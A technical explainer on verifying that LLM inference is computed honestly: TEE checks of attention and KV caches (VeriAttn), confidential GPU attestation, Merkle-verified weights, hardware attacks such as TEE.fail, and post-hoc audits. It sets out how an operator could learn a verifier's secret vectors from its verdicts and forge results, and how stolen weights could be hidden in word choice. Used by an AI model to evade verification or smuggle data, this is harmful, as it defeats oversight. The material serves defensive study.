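3. The GPU returns the exponentials and the weighted sum for its entries.
4. The TEE copies these results into protected memory and checks them against its own keys and values.
5. The TEE adds the two processors' sums together and divides by the total of the exponentials, which gives the attention output.

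The earlier example, in which someone changes a stored value from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0), shows why the second copy matters. The exponentials were 6, 3 and 1, so the correct weighted sum before division is

6 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (6, 4).

Suppose the TEE's secret vector is w = (2, 5). The TEE multiplies each stored value by w, which gives 2, 5 and 5. Weighting these by the exponentials gives 6×2 + 3×5 + 1×5 = 32, which matches the correct sum, (6, 4), multiplied by w: 6×2 + 4×5 = 32. If the GPU's copy is damaged, the GPU returns (3, 4), which gives 26, and the TEE rejects it because its own copy is intact. The check is the same whether the error came from the memory, the GPU's software or a deliberate substitution, because the TEE checks results instead of memory.

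The TEE's copy of the keys and values must be correct when it is stored. They come from ordinary matrix products, which Chen and colleagues leave to the older Slalom-style check. If the TEE runs this check on each new key and value before storing it, an operator can't fill the cache using a model that needs less compute.

### The running projection

The check of the weighted sum has to be cheaper than computing the sum. With t tokens in the cache and vectors of length d, computing the sum takes t × d multiplications, and so does multiplying every stored value by w. VeriAttn avoids repeating the second calculation by storing its results. After t tokens the TEE has the list

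gₜ = (v₁·w, v₂·w, …, vₜ·w).

The next token adds one value to the cache and leaves the others unchanged, so the TEE only has to compute vₜ₊₁·w and append it to its list. In the example, the list is (2, 5, 5), and a new value of (1, 1) extends it to (2, 5, 5, 7). To check the GPU's sum u, the TEE weights the list by the exponentials and compares the total with u·w. Weighting the list takes t multiplications, and computing u·w takes d.

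For 10,000 tokens and vectors of length 128, one repetition of the check takes about 10,000 multiplications, while computing the sum takes 1.28 million. With ten repetitions per check, Chen and colleagues measured 0.27 milliseconds for the check and 3.73 milliseconds for computing the sum in the TEE. The check was 13.8 times faster, close to the factor of about 13 expected from the multiplication counts.

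### Checking the exponentials

Freivalds' method only works for linear operations, so the exponentials need a different test. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the logarithm undoes the exponential and turns products into sums. If sᵢ is the score of token i and yᵢ the exponential that the GPU returns for it, then for any whole numbers aᵢ a correct answer satisfies

log(y₁^a₁ × y₂^a₂ × … × yₜ^aₜ) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₜsₜ.

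The TEE chooses the weights aᵢ at random and keeps them secret. For the right-hand side, it computes the weighted sum of its own stored keys and multiplies that sum once by the query, so it doesn't have to compute each score separately. The left-hand side requires only multiplications and one logarithm.

In the example, the scores are the logarithms of 6, 3 and 1. With secret numbers 2, 1 and 3, the product is 6² × 3 × 1³ = 108, and its logarithm, 4.68, matches the right-hand side. If the GPU returns 2 instead of 6, the product is 12, its logarithm is 2.48, and the TEE rejects the answer. To cheat, the operator has to change at least two exponentials so that the changes cancel out. If the secret numbers range from 1 to N, the chance that the changes cancel exactly is at most 1/N, and the TEE can repeat the test with other secret numbers.

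Here too, the check needs a tolerance for rounding error. The TEE multiplies the gap between the two sides by a secret normal random number before comparing it with the tolerance, which leads to a bound like Ji and colleagues'. The benefit of this step is unclear, because the gap is already a single number that the TEE could compare with the tolerance directly. A direct comparison would also prevent a large gap from passing because the random number was close to zero.

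### Fault tests and memory

Chen and colleagues set each tolerance at twice the largest mismatch they saw in honest runs. They then corrupted results from Qwen3-14B in 1,000 trials for each check in each phase, changing numbers by 1 percent or by 0.01, whichever was larger. VeriAttn rejected every corrupted result and accepted every one of an equal number of clean results. The checks were 11 to 20 times faster than redoing the work in the TEE.

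These errors were random, and a change of 0.01 is large for a small exponential. Chen and colleagues also compared 100 generated tokens per model with ordinary inference, and the most likely token was the same at every position. This shows that rounding errors from an honest operator are harmless. But a dishonest operator could push every result in the same direction, in every layer and for every token, while staying within the tolerance, and the tests don't show whether this could change an answer.

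The design also needs a lot of protected memory. The TEE can't save space by keeping only a hash of the cache, because it needs the actual keys and values for the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* likewise notes that an auditor who holds only a commitment to the weights can't run Freivalds' check on them. At the size calculated earlier for Qwen3-8B, a context of 100,000 tokens takes nearly 14 GiB, so the 128 GB machine that Chen and colleagues used would have room for fewer than ten such contexts. Serving systems that move cache blocks to disks or other machines would need a further check when the blocks return.

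### What the speed-ups leave out

Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn on a cloud virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, with 16 virtual processor cores and an NVIDIA H20 GPU. They ran LLaMA3-3B, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi4-14B, serving one request at a time. The table shows how many times faster VeriAttn was than two other protected designs.

| Measurement | Compared with the earlier TEE–GPU split | Compared with running everything in the TEE |
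|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 6,000-token prompt | 2.60–3.38 | 3.14–5.19 |
| Time per output token, 10,000-token output | 3.86–5.42 | 2.21–3.15 |

Much of the improvement in the first row comes from keeping both processors busy. The GPU returns the exponentials in strips, and the TEE checks one strip while the GPU computes the next. The second row overstates the improvement because the earlier split was slower there than not using the GPU at all. The 2.21 to 3.15 in the last column is a fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues also limited the GPU's copy of the cache to 2,000 tokens, which imitates a busy server but favours a design built for a full GPU.

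Neither column shows how much time verification would add for a provider that now uses an unprotected GPU. Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison, but a rough estimate is possible. In prefill, VeriAttn must move the exponentials from the GPU to the TEE. For a 6,000-token prompt at two bytes per number, that is 72 MB per head per layer, or about 74 GB across LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers of 32 heads each. At the 15 GB per second that Chen and colleagues measured between the GPU and shared memory, the transfer takes almost five seconds, or half that if the system skips the masked half of each table. An unprotected H20 doesn't need this transfer and could process the whole prompt in roughly one second.

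Decoding speed is limited mainly by how fast a processor can read the cache. Chen and colleagues quote up to 4 TB per second for the H20 and up to 500 GB per second for server processors. If both reached these speeds, an unprotected GPU would be eight times as fast as the TEE alone and about 2.5 to 3.6 times as fast as VeriAttn. Slalom was also slower than an unprotected GPU. Tramèr and Boneh found that it ran at most 20 times as fast as doing everything in the TEE, while an unprotected GPU ran at least 50 times as fast as the TEE. A provider should probably expect its GPUs to serve only a fraction of their normal traffic.

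VeriAttn is still about a hundred times faster than zkLLM, a system that proves inference correct with cryptography alone.

### Why the random vectors must stay secret

An operator who knows w can choose an error that the check doesn't detect. In the example, w = (2, 5) and the correct sum is (6, 4). If the GPU returns (1, 6), the check gives 1×2 + 6×5 = 32, the same value as for the correct sum, so the TEE accepts it. Dividing by 10 then gives (0.1, 0.6), and the model generates "no" instead of "yes". Similarly, an operator who knows that the secret numbers for the exponentials are 2, 1 and 3 can return 3, 12 and 1, because 3² × 12¹ × 1³ is also 108.

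A leak from the TEE would therefore let the operator forge results as well as read data. Chen and colleagues mention that side channels, such as timing or memory access patterns, can undermine integrity by exposing secrets used for verification. They exclude such attacks and denial of service from their threat model.

The verdicts also leak information, because the operator can see whether the TEE continues or stops after each check. Tramèr and Boneh show that using the same secret for n checks raises the chance of a successful forgery by at most a factor of n. If that chance starts at one in a trillion, a billion checks could raise it to about one in a thousand. The leak is slow because Slalom's check is exact, and each rejection rules out only a tiny share of the possible secrets. Merbaum and colleagues still list this leakage as a weakness of Slalom.

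The Gaussian check's tolerance seems to make the leak much faster. This is an inference from VeriAttn's published algorithm. None of these papers works through this case, and nobody has demonstrated the attack. Take w = (2, 5) again and a tolerance of 0.1. The operator adds a growing error to the first number of an honest result. The TEE accepts errors up to 0.05, because 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, and rejects larger ones. The same test on the second number gives a limit of 0.02. From these limits, the operator learns that the sizes of the two secret entries are in the ratio 2 to 5. One more attempt, with an error of (0.05, −0.02), shows whether they have the same sign. After that, the operator can add any multiple of (−5, 2) without detection.

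Finding each of the 128 entries to within 1 percent would take roughly a thousand attempts, after which errors about a hundred times larger than before would pass. Using ten vectors makes the search harder, because the TEE gives one verdict for all of them, but it still leaves 118 independent directions in which the check can't detect an error.

Since the search produces hundreds of rejections, a simple defence would be for the TEE to replace its secret vectors after each one. Chen and colleagues don't say whether VeriAttn does this. Their proof for the exponentials assumes that the GPU commits to its answer before the TEE draws the secret numbers, but in their algorithm the TEE draws them in advance. The order makes no difference for the first check, because the operator knows nothing about the numbers yet, but it matters once the operator has seen verdicts based on them.

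Drawing a new w for every check would be safest, but it would make the running projection useless, because the TEE would have to multiply the entire cache by each new vector. Replacing the vectors occasionally is practical. Computing the projections for ten new vectors takes about as long as ten weighted sums, or 37 milliseconds at 10,000 tokens on Chen and colleagues' machine. Doing this every 100 tokens would add about 0.4 milliseconds per token to a check that takes 0.27 milliseconds.

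*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the stricter approach in a related field, where two servers compute on data that neither may see. A small protected module beside the GPU freezes the exact bytes of a result before drawing the random numbers for the check, and later uses only those bytes. If any check fails, the module stops accepting the random material from that period.

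Maverick, by Merbaum and colleagues, needs no secret. It encodes the weight matrix in advance with an error-correcting code, which spreads even a single wrong number in the GPU's answer over a large share of the encoded positions. The verifier can therefore check just a few positions, chosen at random after the answer arrives. Anyone can inspect the encoded matrix, and the result of one check doesn't help the operator predict which positions will be checked next. The method relies on a matrix that everyone knows in advance, so it works for weights but not for a growing cache. Maverick has the client compute attention instead.

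### AttestLLM: occasional checks of the weights

A TEE does much less work if it checks the model only occasionally. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for phones and similar devices that come with a model installed. The device maker wants to stop resellers from replacing the model.

Before shipping the device, the maker slightly adjusts the model's weights so that each layer contains a hidden signature, 20 bits long on average. A timer in the TEE triggers a check, by default after every 100 tokens. The TEE then copies a few randomly chosen layers into protected memory and reads each layer's signature by running the layer on stored test inputs and decoding the output with a secret matrix. If any bit is wrong, the device resets.

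Suppose an attacker replaces 4 of a model's 36 layers and the TEE checks 4 layers each time. The chance that one check misses all the replaced layers is

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (36 × 35 × 34 × 33) ≈ 0.61.

Over a 1,000-token conversation with ten checks, the attacker's chance of escaping all of them falls to about 0.7 percent. If the attacker replaces only one layer, the chance is 31 percent. A short answer may end before the first check.

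These figures assume that the attacker can't influence the choice of layers, so the security argument holds only if the TEE makes that choice. Zhang and colleagues place the choice inside the TEE in their security analysis, but their description of the protocol places it in the unprotected part of the device.

The checks increased the time per token by 8 to 9 percent on average compared with unprotected inference on the same device. This is far less than VeriAttn's likely overhead, but AttestLLM checks only the weights. It runs the sampled layers on stored test inputs, never on the user's conversation, so it wouldn't detect a corrupted KV cache or a wrong attention result. It also relies on a trusted operating system to report changes to the memory that holds the model, but on a provider's server the operator controls the operating system.

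## Running the whole serving stack on attested hardware

VeriAttn is slow because a trusted processor has to check everything that an untrusted GPU returns. A GPU with its own TEE makes these checks unnecessary. The model, the serving process and the KV cache can then all stay inside one protected zone, made up of a confidential virtual machine (VM), which the processor isolates as a TEE, and one or more GPUs in confidential mode. The GPU reads the cache at full speed, and the verifier doesn't need a second copy of it.

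On an ordinary server, the operator can write to GPU memory from the host and change any key or value in the cache. In confidential mode, the hardware blocks these writes. The client verifies that approved software is running in this mode, and relies on that software to load the right weights, compute correctly and return the real answer. Cai and colleagues consider TEEs the most robust defence against a provider that substitutes a cheaper model. The client has to trust the chipmakers instead of the provider's honesty.

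### From keys in the chips to the client's connection

The client can't inspect the server, so it relies on signatures that lead back to secrets in the chips. Asad and colleagues describe how this works for AMD processors. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the key each chip uses to sign its reports. That key changes with the chip's firmware version. A client should keep its own copy of AMD's root certificate, because someone who controls the network could otherwise supply a fake one.

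NVIDIA has published little about how its GPUs perform attestation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for the H100 by monitoring the driver and reading patents. Each GPU has a secret identity key in its fuses. The GPU derives a second key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses that key to sign a report with 64 records of firmware and settings.

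The processor's evidence and the GPU's evidence connect in four steps:

1. The NVIDIA driver inside the VM and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it to protect the traffic between them.
2. Software in the VM checks the GPU's certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the GPU's report with NVIDIA's reference values. If everything matches, the GPU may start work.
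3. The VM creates a key for its encrypted connection to clients. The processor signs a report that contains the hash of this key and the measurement of the VM's software.
4. The client checks the signature, the measurement and the hash of the key.

In this arrangement the client has no direct evidence about the GPU. It trusts the GPU because the measured software will not use one that fails the check. The client also has to know which measurement to expect. Anyone with the source code can compute it, but only if the build is reproducible to the last byte, because even one different timestamp in a program file changes the measurement.

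### Which links and memories are encrypted

Encryption hides data, authentication reveals changes to it, and access control only keeps other software from reaching it. Current hardware combines these protections differently in each place.

| Where the data is | Encrypted? | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|
| The VM's private memory on the host | Yes | Strong against the operator's software, weak against physical attacks |
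| The PCIe link between processor and GPU | Yes, apart from some control information | Authentication and counters |
| GPU memory | Probably not | Access control |
| NVLink, the direct link between GPUs (Hopper generation, such as the H100) | No | None |
| NVLink (Blackwell generation, such as the B200) | Yes | Authentication |
| Disks and the network | Only if software does it | Only if software does it |

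An AMD processor keeps a table with an entry for every 4 KB page of host memory, recording which VM owns the page and at what address that VM should see it. If the operator swaps in a different page, which the VM has not approved, the next access raises a fault and the VM should shut down. As Asad and colleagues summarise the guarantee, a VM that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an error. The table tracks ownership, however, and contains no hashes of the data.

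Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements, and Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes data in GPU memory as encrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) states that weights are unencrypted in the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, because decrypting them at every access would take too long. Neither paper that reports encryption includes a test of it, so it is safer to assume that only access control protects GPU memory. Access control can't detect accidental bit flips, so Yamamoto and Matsuura's checksum is still useful inside the protected zone.

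Gu and colleagues tested the barrier around an H100 by reading every address in the 16 MB window through which the host normally controls the GPU. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 returned nonzero values, and no public document explains what they are. The queue that carries commands from the driver to the GPU had unencrypted pointers. An operator could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands, but not to forge new ones. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish how NVIDIA protects CUDA, the closed-source software that moves most model data, and could only infer that it uses the same encrypted channels. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

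### Modelwrap: checking the weights at every read

The weights start out on a disk that the operator controls. Tinfoil protects them with Modelwrap, an open-source tool. Modelwrap downloads a particular version of a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and packs the files into a read-only disk image. It then computes the image's Merkle root. Anyone can repeat these steps and compare the root with the one in the server's attested start-up options. A quantized copy of the model has a different root.

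A tree with four blocks shows how the check works. To keep the numbers small, this example uses a single number for each block and a simple hash. The hash of a block x is the last two digits of 7x + 3, and the hash of a pair (a, b) is the last two digits of 3a + 7b.

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Blocks | 12, 7, 30, 5 |
| Hashes of the blocks | 87, 52, 13, 38 |
| Hashes of the pairs | 25, 05 |
| Root | 10 |

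Suppose the server reads the third block, 30. It also reads two hashes from the disk, 38 for the neighbouring block and 25 for the other pair. It computes 13 from the block, 05 from 13 and 38, and 10 from 25 and 05. The 10 matches the attested root, so the server accepts the block. If the operator has changed the block to 31, the same steps give 20, 26 and 57, and the server rejects it. Swapping the first two blocks also changes the root, to 30, because the root depends on the order of the blocks as well as their contents.

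The operator could also alter the hashes on the disk. With this toy hash, the operator could easily find values that lead back to 10, but SHA-256 prevents this.

Modelwrap uses the Linux kernel's dm-verity to do this for every 4 KB block. Each block can hold 128 hashes, so the tree for 140 GB of weights needs only four levels, and the hashes take up about 0.8 percent of the image. If a block fails the check, vLLM receives a read error instead of the data. A signature on the model files would be weaker, because the operator could replace the files after the server had checked it. Tinfoil found that loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80 percent longer with the dm-verity check. The server normally loads the model only once per start, and inference then runs at full speed.

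### What a changing cache needs

A root fixed at start-up can't cover a cache that grows with every token. This doesn't matter while the cache stays in GPU memory, because the operator can't write to it there. But serving systems also move blocks to host memory, disks and other machines. The software needs authenticated encryption for blocks that leave the protected zone. This method uses a secret key to turn each block into ciphertext and a short tag. Without the key, the operator can't read the block, change it unnoticed or create a valid one. The tag can also cover information outside the block, such as the block's position in the prompt.

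A tag on the contents alone would leave the operator free to return the wrong block, since every block from the same server has a valid tag. The tag therefore has to cover everything that distinguishes one block from another:

| Fact covered by the tag | Substitution that it reveals |
|---|---|
| The request or, for a shared prefix, the hash of all tokens up to the end of the block | A block from another customer or prompt |
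| Position | Two blocks of the same prompt in the wrong order |
| Layer | Keys from layer 12 in place of those from layer 13 |
| Model version | A block that the previous version of the model computed |
| Write counter | An older copy of the same block |

The VM has to take these facts from its own records when it checks the tag. If it reads them from the disk along with the block, the operator can supply an old block with matching old facts, and the check passes.

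The counter provides freshness. Suppose a software error fills a block with wrong values, and the VM encrypts it and writes it to disk as version 1. The VM later notices the error, recomputes the block and writes version 2. If the operator puts version 1 back, its tag is still valid, so only the counter reveals the substitution. This matters less for most shared prefix blocks, because a finished block doesn't change and an older copy is normally just as good. At 8 bytes per block, the counters for a 100,000-token context take up 50 KB, compared with nearly 14 GiB for the cache itself.

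### Following a block to another machine and back

Suppose vLLM moves a block from a GPU to a disk, and a second server later needs it.

1. The first GPU encrypts the block and writes it to a staging buffer, an area of host memory that the operator can access. The driver in the VM checks it and decrypts it into private memory.
2. The VM encrypts the block again, with a tag that covers the facts in the table, and writes it to the disk. Ordinary disk encryption isn't enough, because it usually hides data without detecting changes.
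3. The second server asks for the key to the block. Whoever holds the key, such as the first VM, releases it only if the second server's attestation report shows approved software.
4. The second server reads the block, checks the tag and sends the block to its own GPU over another encrypted link. If the tag is wrong, the server recomputes the block from the prompt.

The encryption between VM and GPU can't replace the tag for storage. Gu and colleagues found that both ends of this link advance a counter with each transfer, so the GPU rejects anything recorded earlier. This helps against replay on the link, but it means a block can't be encrypted once and fetched back later under the same protection. The counter also rules out a simple version of the storage layout mentioned earlier, in which the GPU exchanges blocks directly with a solid-state drive.

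Restarts are also difficult because the counters are in the VM's private memory and disappear when the VM stops, so a new VM can't tell which copy on the disk is the latest. It can start with a new key and discard the old cache, or get the counters from another attested machine that kept running. Discarding the cache is simpler, but it loses the benefit of services such as PegaFlow, which keep the cache across restarts.

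If many servers share one key, an attacker who extracts it from one server can write valid cache blocks for all of them. Separate keys for each customer would limit the damage. Arthur Rasmusson of the storage company Lightbits Labs proposed this in the talk *Extending the Chain of Trust into the KV Cache* (2026) at the Boot Security Mastery Conference. The proposed design would also attest each server and check the integrity of every cached block. The talk's abstract describes the design as a goal for the company's product and includes no measurements.

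### Overhead and availability

Confidential mode reduces speed far less than VeriAttn does. Cai and colleagues served an 8-billion-parameter model through vLLM on an H100 and found that confidential mode cut throughput by 15 percent with one request at a time, but only 3 percent with 64 at once. A busy provider will usually be closer to 3 percent. The delay before the first token grew by 9 percent with one request and 16 percent with 64.

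With carefully configured software on B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of about 1.5 percent with four GPUs and 3 percent with eight, for a model with 229 billion parameters. With standard settings the loss was often 30 to 40 percent, mainly because the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds every time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work. In a test program that imitated one decoding step with 181 such pieces, confidential mode increased the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded all the pieces and submitted them together, the increase was only 4 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops attestation tools, but their results are consistent with those of university researchers Cai and colleagues.

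None of these figures includes the overhead of moving cache blocks. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypted transfers between host and GPU reach only about 10 GB per second. Each GPU's encryption runs on a single processor core, and extra threads don't help. At that speed, bringing back the 100,000-token context takes about 1.5 seconds. It would take a quarter of a second at the theoretical limit of an unencrypted PCIe 5.0 link, which is about 64 GB per second. Blocks on disk also need the encryption described above. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between servers. Coding agents take most of their context from the cache, so their slowdown could be much larger than the headline figures if their blocks are often outside GPU memory.

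Newer hardware should reduce this overhead by giving the GPU direct access to the VM's private memory. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained initial support for this in February 2026, but NVIDIA's drivers still used staging buffers.

*Confidential LLM Inference* reported in September 2025 that only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s in confidential mode for production use, and that no cloud provider offered the newer B100s in this mode. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were testing a server with eight B200s.

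### Flaws in the attested software

The protected zone contains an operating system, NVIDIA's driver, vLLM and closed-source libraries, and a flaw in any of them can corrupt the cache from inside. The memory bugs that KVGuard detects and the label collisions that Wu and colleagues found would do the same damage in a confidential VM as outside one, and the attestation report would still be valid.

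Attackers can exploit such flaws through ordinary requests. The measurement is taken at launch, so a later break-in doesn't change it. Asad and colleagues point out a worse case, in which an attacker takes over the VM before it requests its report. The attacker can then put the hash of their own key into the report, and a client that checks everything correctly will connect to the attacker.

Dividing the VM can limit the damage. SEV-SNP provides four privilege levels within a VM, and a small program at the highest level can keep memory that even a compromised operating system in the same VM can't read or change. A program that holds the keys for cache blocks and checks their tags could run there. It would stop hijacked software from stealing the keys, but it couldn't verify that a new block from that software was correct. That requires repeating the computation, either immediately or in a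 later audit.

### Attacks on the hardware

SEV-SNP is meant to withstand an operator who controls all the other software on the server, but researchers have broken it several times with software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one such attack, the root secret extraction mentioned earlier, on AMD's Milan processors. Asad and colleagues note that AMD has patched the initial flaw. But anyone who has a chip's root secret can forge reports with any firmware version, so a client can't protect itself by requiring the latest one.

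Two other attacks affect memory directly. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a 2026 attack that misconfigures an AMD processor's internal connections during start-up. It gives the operator full read and write access to a VM's memory and allows forged attestation reports. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a report that an operator can make the security processor copy outdated data, so a VM's latest changes disappear. This freshness failure occurs inside the protected zone, where cache blocks normally have no counter of their own.

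Physical attacks are harder to fix. Since 2025, researchers have demonstrated three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the price of the devices used in the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000.

- WireTap passively records encrypted data on its way to DDR4 memory. The same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form, so an attacker can gradually work out what some of it means.
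- Battering RAM redirects memory accesses on DDR4 systems. According to its developers, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), this allows an attacker to corrupt encrypted memory or put old contents back.
- TEE.fail extends passive recording to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel server whose attestation status was fully up to date, and with it they could sign valid reports for software that ran without any protection. They also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. This worked because the software that checks the GPU is supposed to run inside the VM, and the VM's own report was forged. One of the programs they ran this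 way was a user interface for an LLM.

They also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines share a master key. One machine's secrets were enough to obtain the master key and read the whole network's confidential data. A KV cache with one key for all servers would have the same weakness.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which the operator already has but an intruder would need to gain. GPU memory is harder to reach than host memory because it is in the same package as the GPU, and Gu and colleagues expect that opening the package would often destroy the chip. But an operator who can forge attestation reports doesn't need to open the package, and can run the model on an unprotected GPU instead.

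The chip makers consider these attacks outside the scope of their products. Intel (2025) stated that its memory encryption offers no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers, and that it wouldn't register the problem as a vulnerability. It pointed to an optional integrity mode on recent Xeon processors, which helps against redirection as in Battering RAM. Intel kept this position in a later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said it planned no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and gave the same answer for redirection in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD has made exceptions, such as the updates it released in December 2025 against a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

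A full repair would require new hardware. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers behind Battering RAM see no way to fix it with software or firmware. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), an earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks by encrypting data differently at every write, but Intel dropped it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

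Current remedies concern where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues recommend that clients verify that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific processors known to be in one. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the machines they control by their certificates, and *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsements by organisations. These measures help when an inference provider rents servers from an independent data centre, because the provider would then need the data centre's help to attach an interposer. If the provider owns the data centre, the client has to rely on the provider's assurance that nobody has tampered with the memory.

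## Recording the computation and checking it afterwards

Confidential hardware has to protect every machine that serves answers, for as long as it serves them. The alternative is to let ordinary GPUs run at full speed, record what they compute, and check parts of the record later on a machine outside the operator's control. The checking machines can be slow and simple, and a provider needs far fewer of them than machines that serve answers.

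The problems a later check can find depend on what was recorded. Some designs save results from inside the model, while others save only the text and the random seed used to generate it. A damaged KV cache is much easier to find when the internal results were saved.

### AFTUNE: hashes between groups of layers

AFTUNE, the system by Jin and colleagues, divides a model's layers into groups and saves the numbers that pass from each group to the next. The GPU splits these numbers into chunks and hashes the chunks in parallel. The main processor hashes the list of chunk hashes into a single value, which goes to the client. The output of one group is the input of the next, so one hash covers both, and a model with 32 layers in groups of four needs nine hashes per request.

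An audit has four steps:

1. After receiving the hashes, the client picks a group of layers.
2. A TEE at the provider's site loads the group's weights and the saved numbers at its two boundaries, and checks them against the hashes.
3. The TEE runs the group's layers on the saved input.
4. It compares the result with the saved output, allowing for rounding error, and sends the client the verdict.

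The weights never leave the provider, so this also works for secret models. The TEE needs room for only one group at a time. It had 16 GB of memory in the tests.

The provider computes the hashes itself, but it can't produce a record that is consistent everywhere without running the model honestly at least once. Suppose it replaces the fifth of eight groups with layers that need less compute. If the provider commits to the output of those layers, the TEE gets a different result when it replays group five. If the provider commits to the correct output, it has to compute that output first and then rerun groups six to eight, because their recorded results no longer follow from the recorded input. The first boundary must also match the client's prompt, the last must match the answer, and the weights must match a hash that the provider published in advance. But the client checks only a few groups,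 and as *Seal, Then Sample* notes, a committed record can still hold invalid computation outside the checked region.

Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on inference and on fine-tuning, in which a provider trains an existing model further on a client's data. The ranges in the table cover different group sizes.

| Measurement | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for inference | 7–15% | 4–14% |
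| Extra time for full fine-tuning | 11–28% | 18–36% |
| Storage per inference request | 0.9–3.2 MB | 0.8–3.8 MB |
| Time to check an inference request in the TEE | 18–27 s | 6–13 s |

Fine-tuning has the higher overhead because AFTUNE must also hash changing weights and gradients. Larger groups make serving cheaper and checking slower.

The inference requests in these tests were probably short. Each token of Llama-3.1-8B adds 4,096 numbers, or 8 KB at two bytes each, to every saved boundary, so a few megabytes correspond to a few dozen tokens. For the coding agent with 100,000 tokens of context, each saved boundary would take about 0.8 GB.

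Jin and colleagues treat each request as a single pass through the model and don't discuss the KV cache, but their record would help to check it. A token's key and value in a given layer depend only on the numbers that enter that layer. If the provider saves the boundary numbers for every token, the TEE can rebuild the keys and values for the group it is checking without the provider's cache. If the GPU read an altered value from the cache in layer 10, the saved output of that layer's group would differ from the TEE's result, even if the model still generated the same token. The TEE would detect the difference only if it processed the whole context for that group and the difference was larger than the rounding error.

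### The tolerance gap at bfloat16

AFTUNE accepts a group if the relative error

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖

is below a set tolerance, where y is the saved output, ŷ is the TEE's result and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Rounding errors build up over the layers in a group, so larger groups need a larger tolerance.

Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tamper with the computation while staying within this tolerance. They let the attacker change the numbers at every boundary at once and searched for the smallest changes that would alter the model's prediction. With bfloat16 arithmetic, many of these changes were about the same size as honest rounding errors, so no tolerance could catch them without also rejecting many honest results. With float32, which uses four bytes per number, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest successful attack was easy to distinguish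 from them.

Jin and colleagues point out that the attack would be hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker has to solve an optimisation problem for each request while the client waits for an answer. This argument is weaker for shared system prompts, which an attacker can study for hours. They describe the difficulty as a mitigation without a guarantee and recommend float32 as the minimum precision for inference.

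Providers usually serve models in bfloat16 or smaller formats, so following this advice and switching to float32 would at least double the memory needed for weights and cache. AFTUNE's experiments used bfloat16 by default, so the inference overhead of 4 to 15 percent probably doesn't include the added overhead of float32.

### A separate verification server

A provider may also want to check its own machines, in case an intruder has taken over some of them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who steals a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, for example through small changes in word choice. An accomplice posing as a customer collects and decodes the answers.

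In one design, a gateway between the customers and the inference server logs each prompt, each answer and the random seed the server used to generate it. An isolated verification server picks logged requests at random and reruns them with a trusted copy of the model and code. The company's security team investigates large discrepancies.

Checking an answer takes less work than generating it. The verification server feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model together, as if both were a prompt. This single prefill pass gives the model's scores for the next token at every position, based on the text the customer received. If the server generated the answer again instead, one different word would change the rest of it. According to Rinberg and colleagues, prefill typically processes 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as generation. The verification server also has no customers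 waiting, so its software can be simpler and easier to inspect.

An appendix lists five assumptions on which the design depends:

| Assumption | What the intruder could do otherwise | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The verification server runs its code correctly | Make it approve everything | A TEE, simple code, or several servers run by independent teams |
| The log holds every message exactly as sent | Log a clean answer and send a different one | Hash trees over the logs and models, signed by a trusted logging device |
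| The intruder can't predict or influence the choice of requests to check | Hide data only in unchecked answers | Random selection inside a TEE |
| The verification server doesn't leak the weights itself | Steal them from there | A strict limit on its outgoing data |
| The intruder can't influence the random seeds | Pick seeds for which honest answers spell out the stolen data | A trusted random number generator and a limit on retries |

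The last assumption conflicts with the body of the paper, which allows outside attackers to control the random seeds. According to the appendix, the guarantees degrade sharply if attackers can control the seeds, so a provider using this design shouldn't let customers choose their own.

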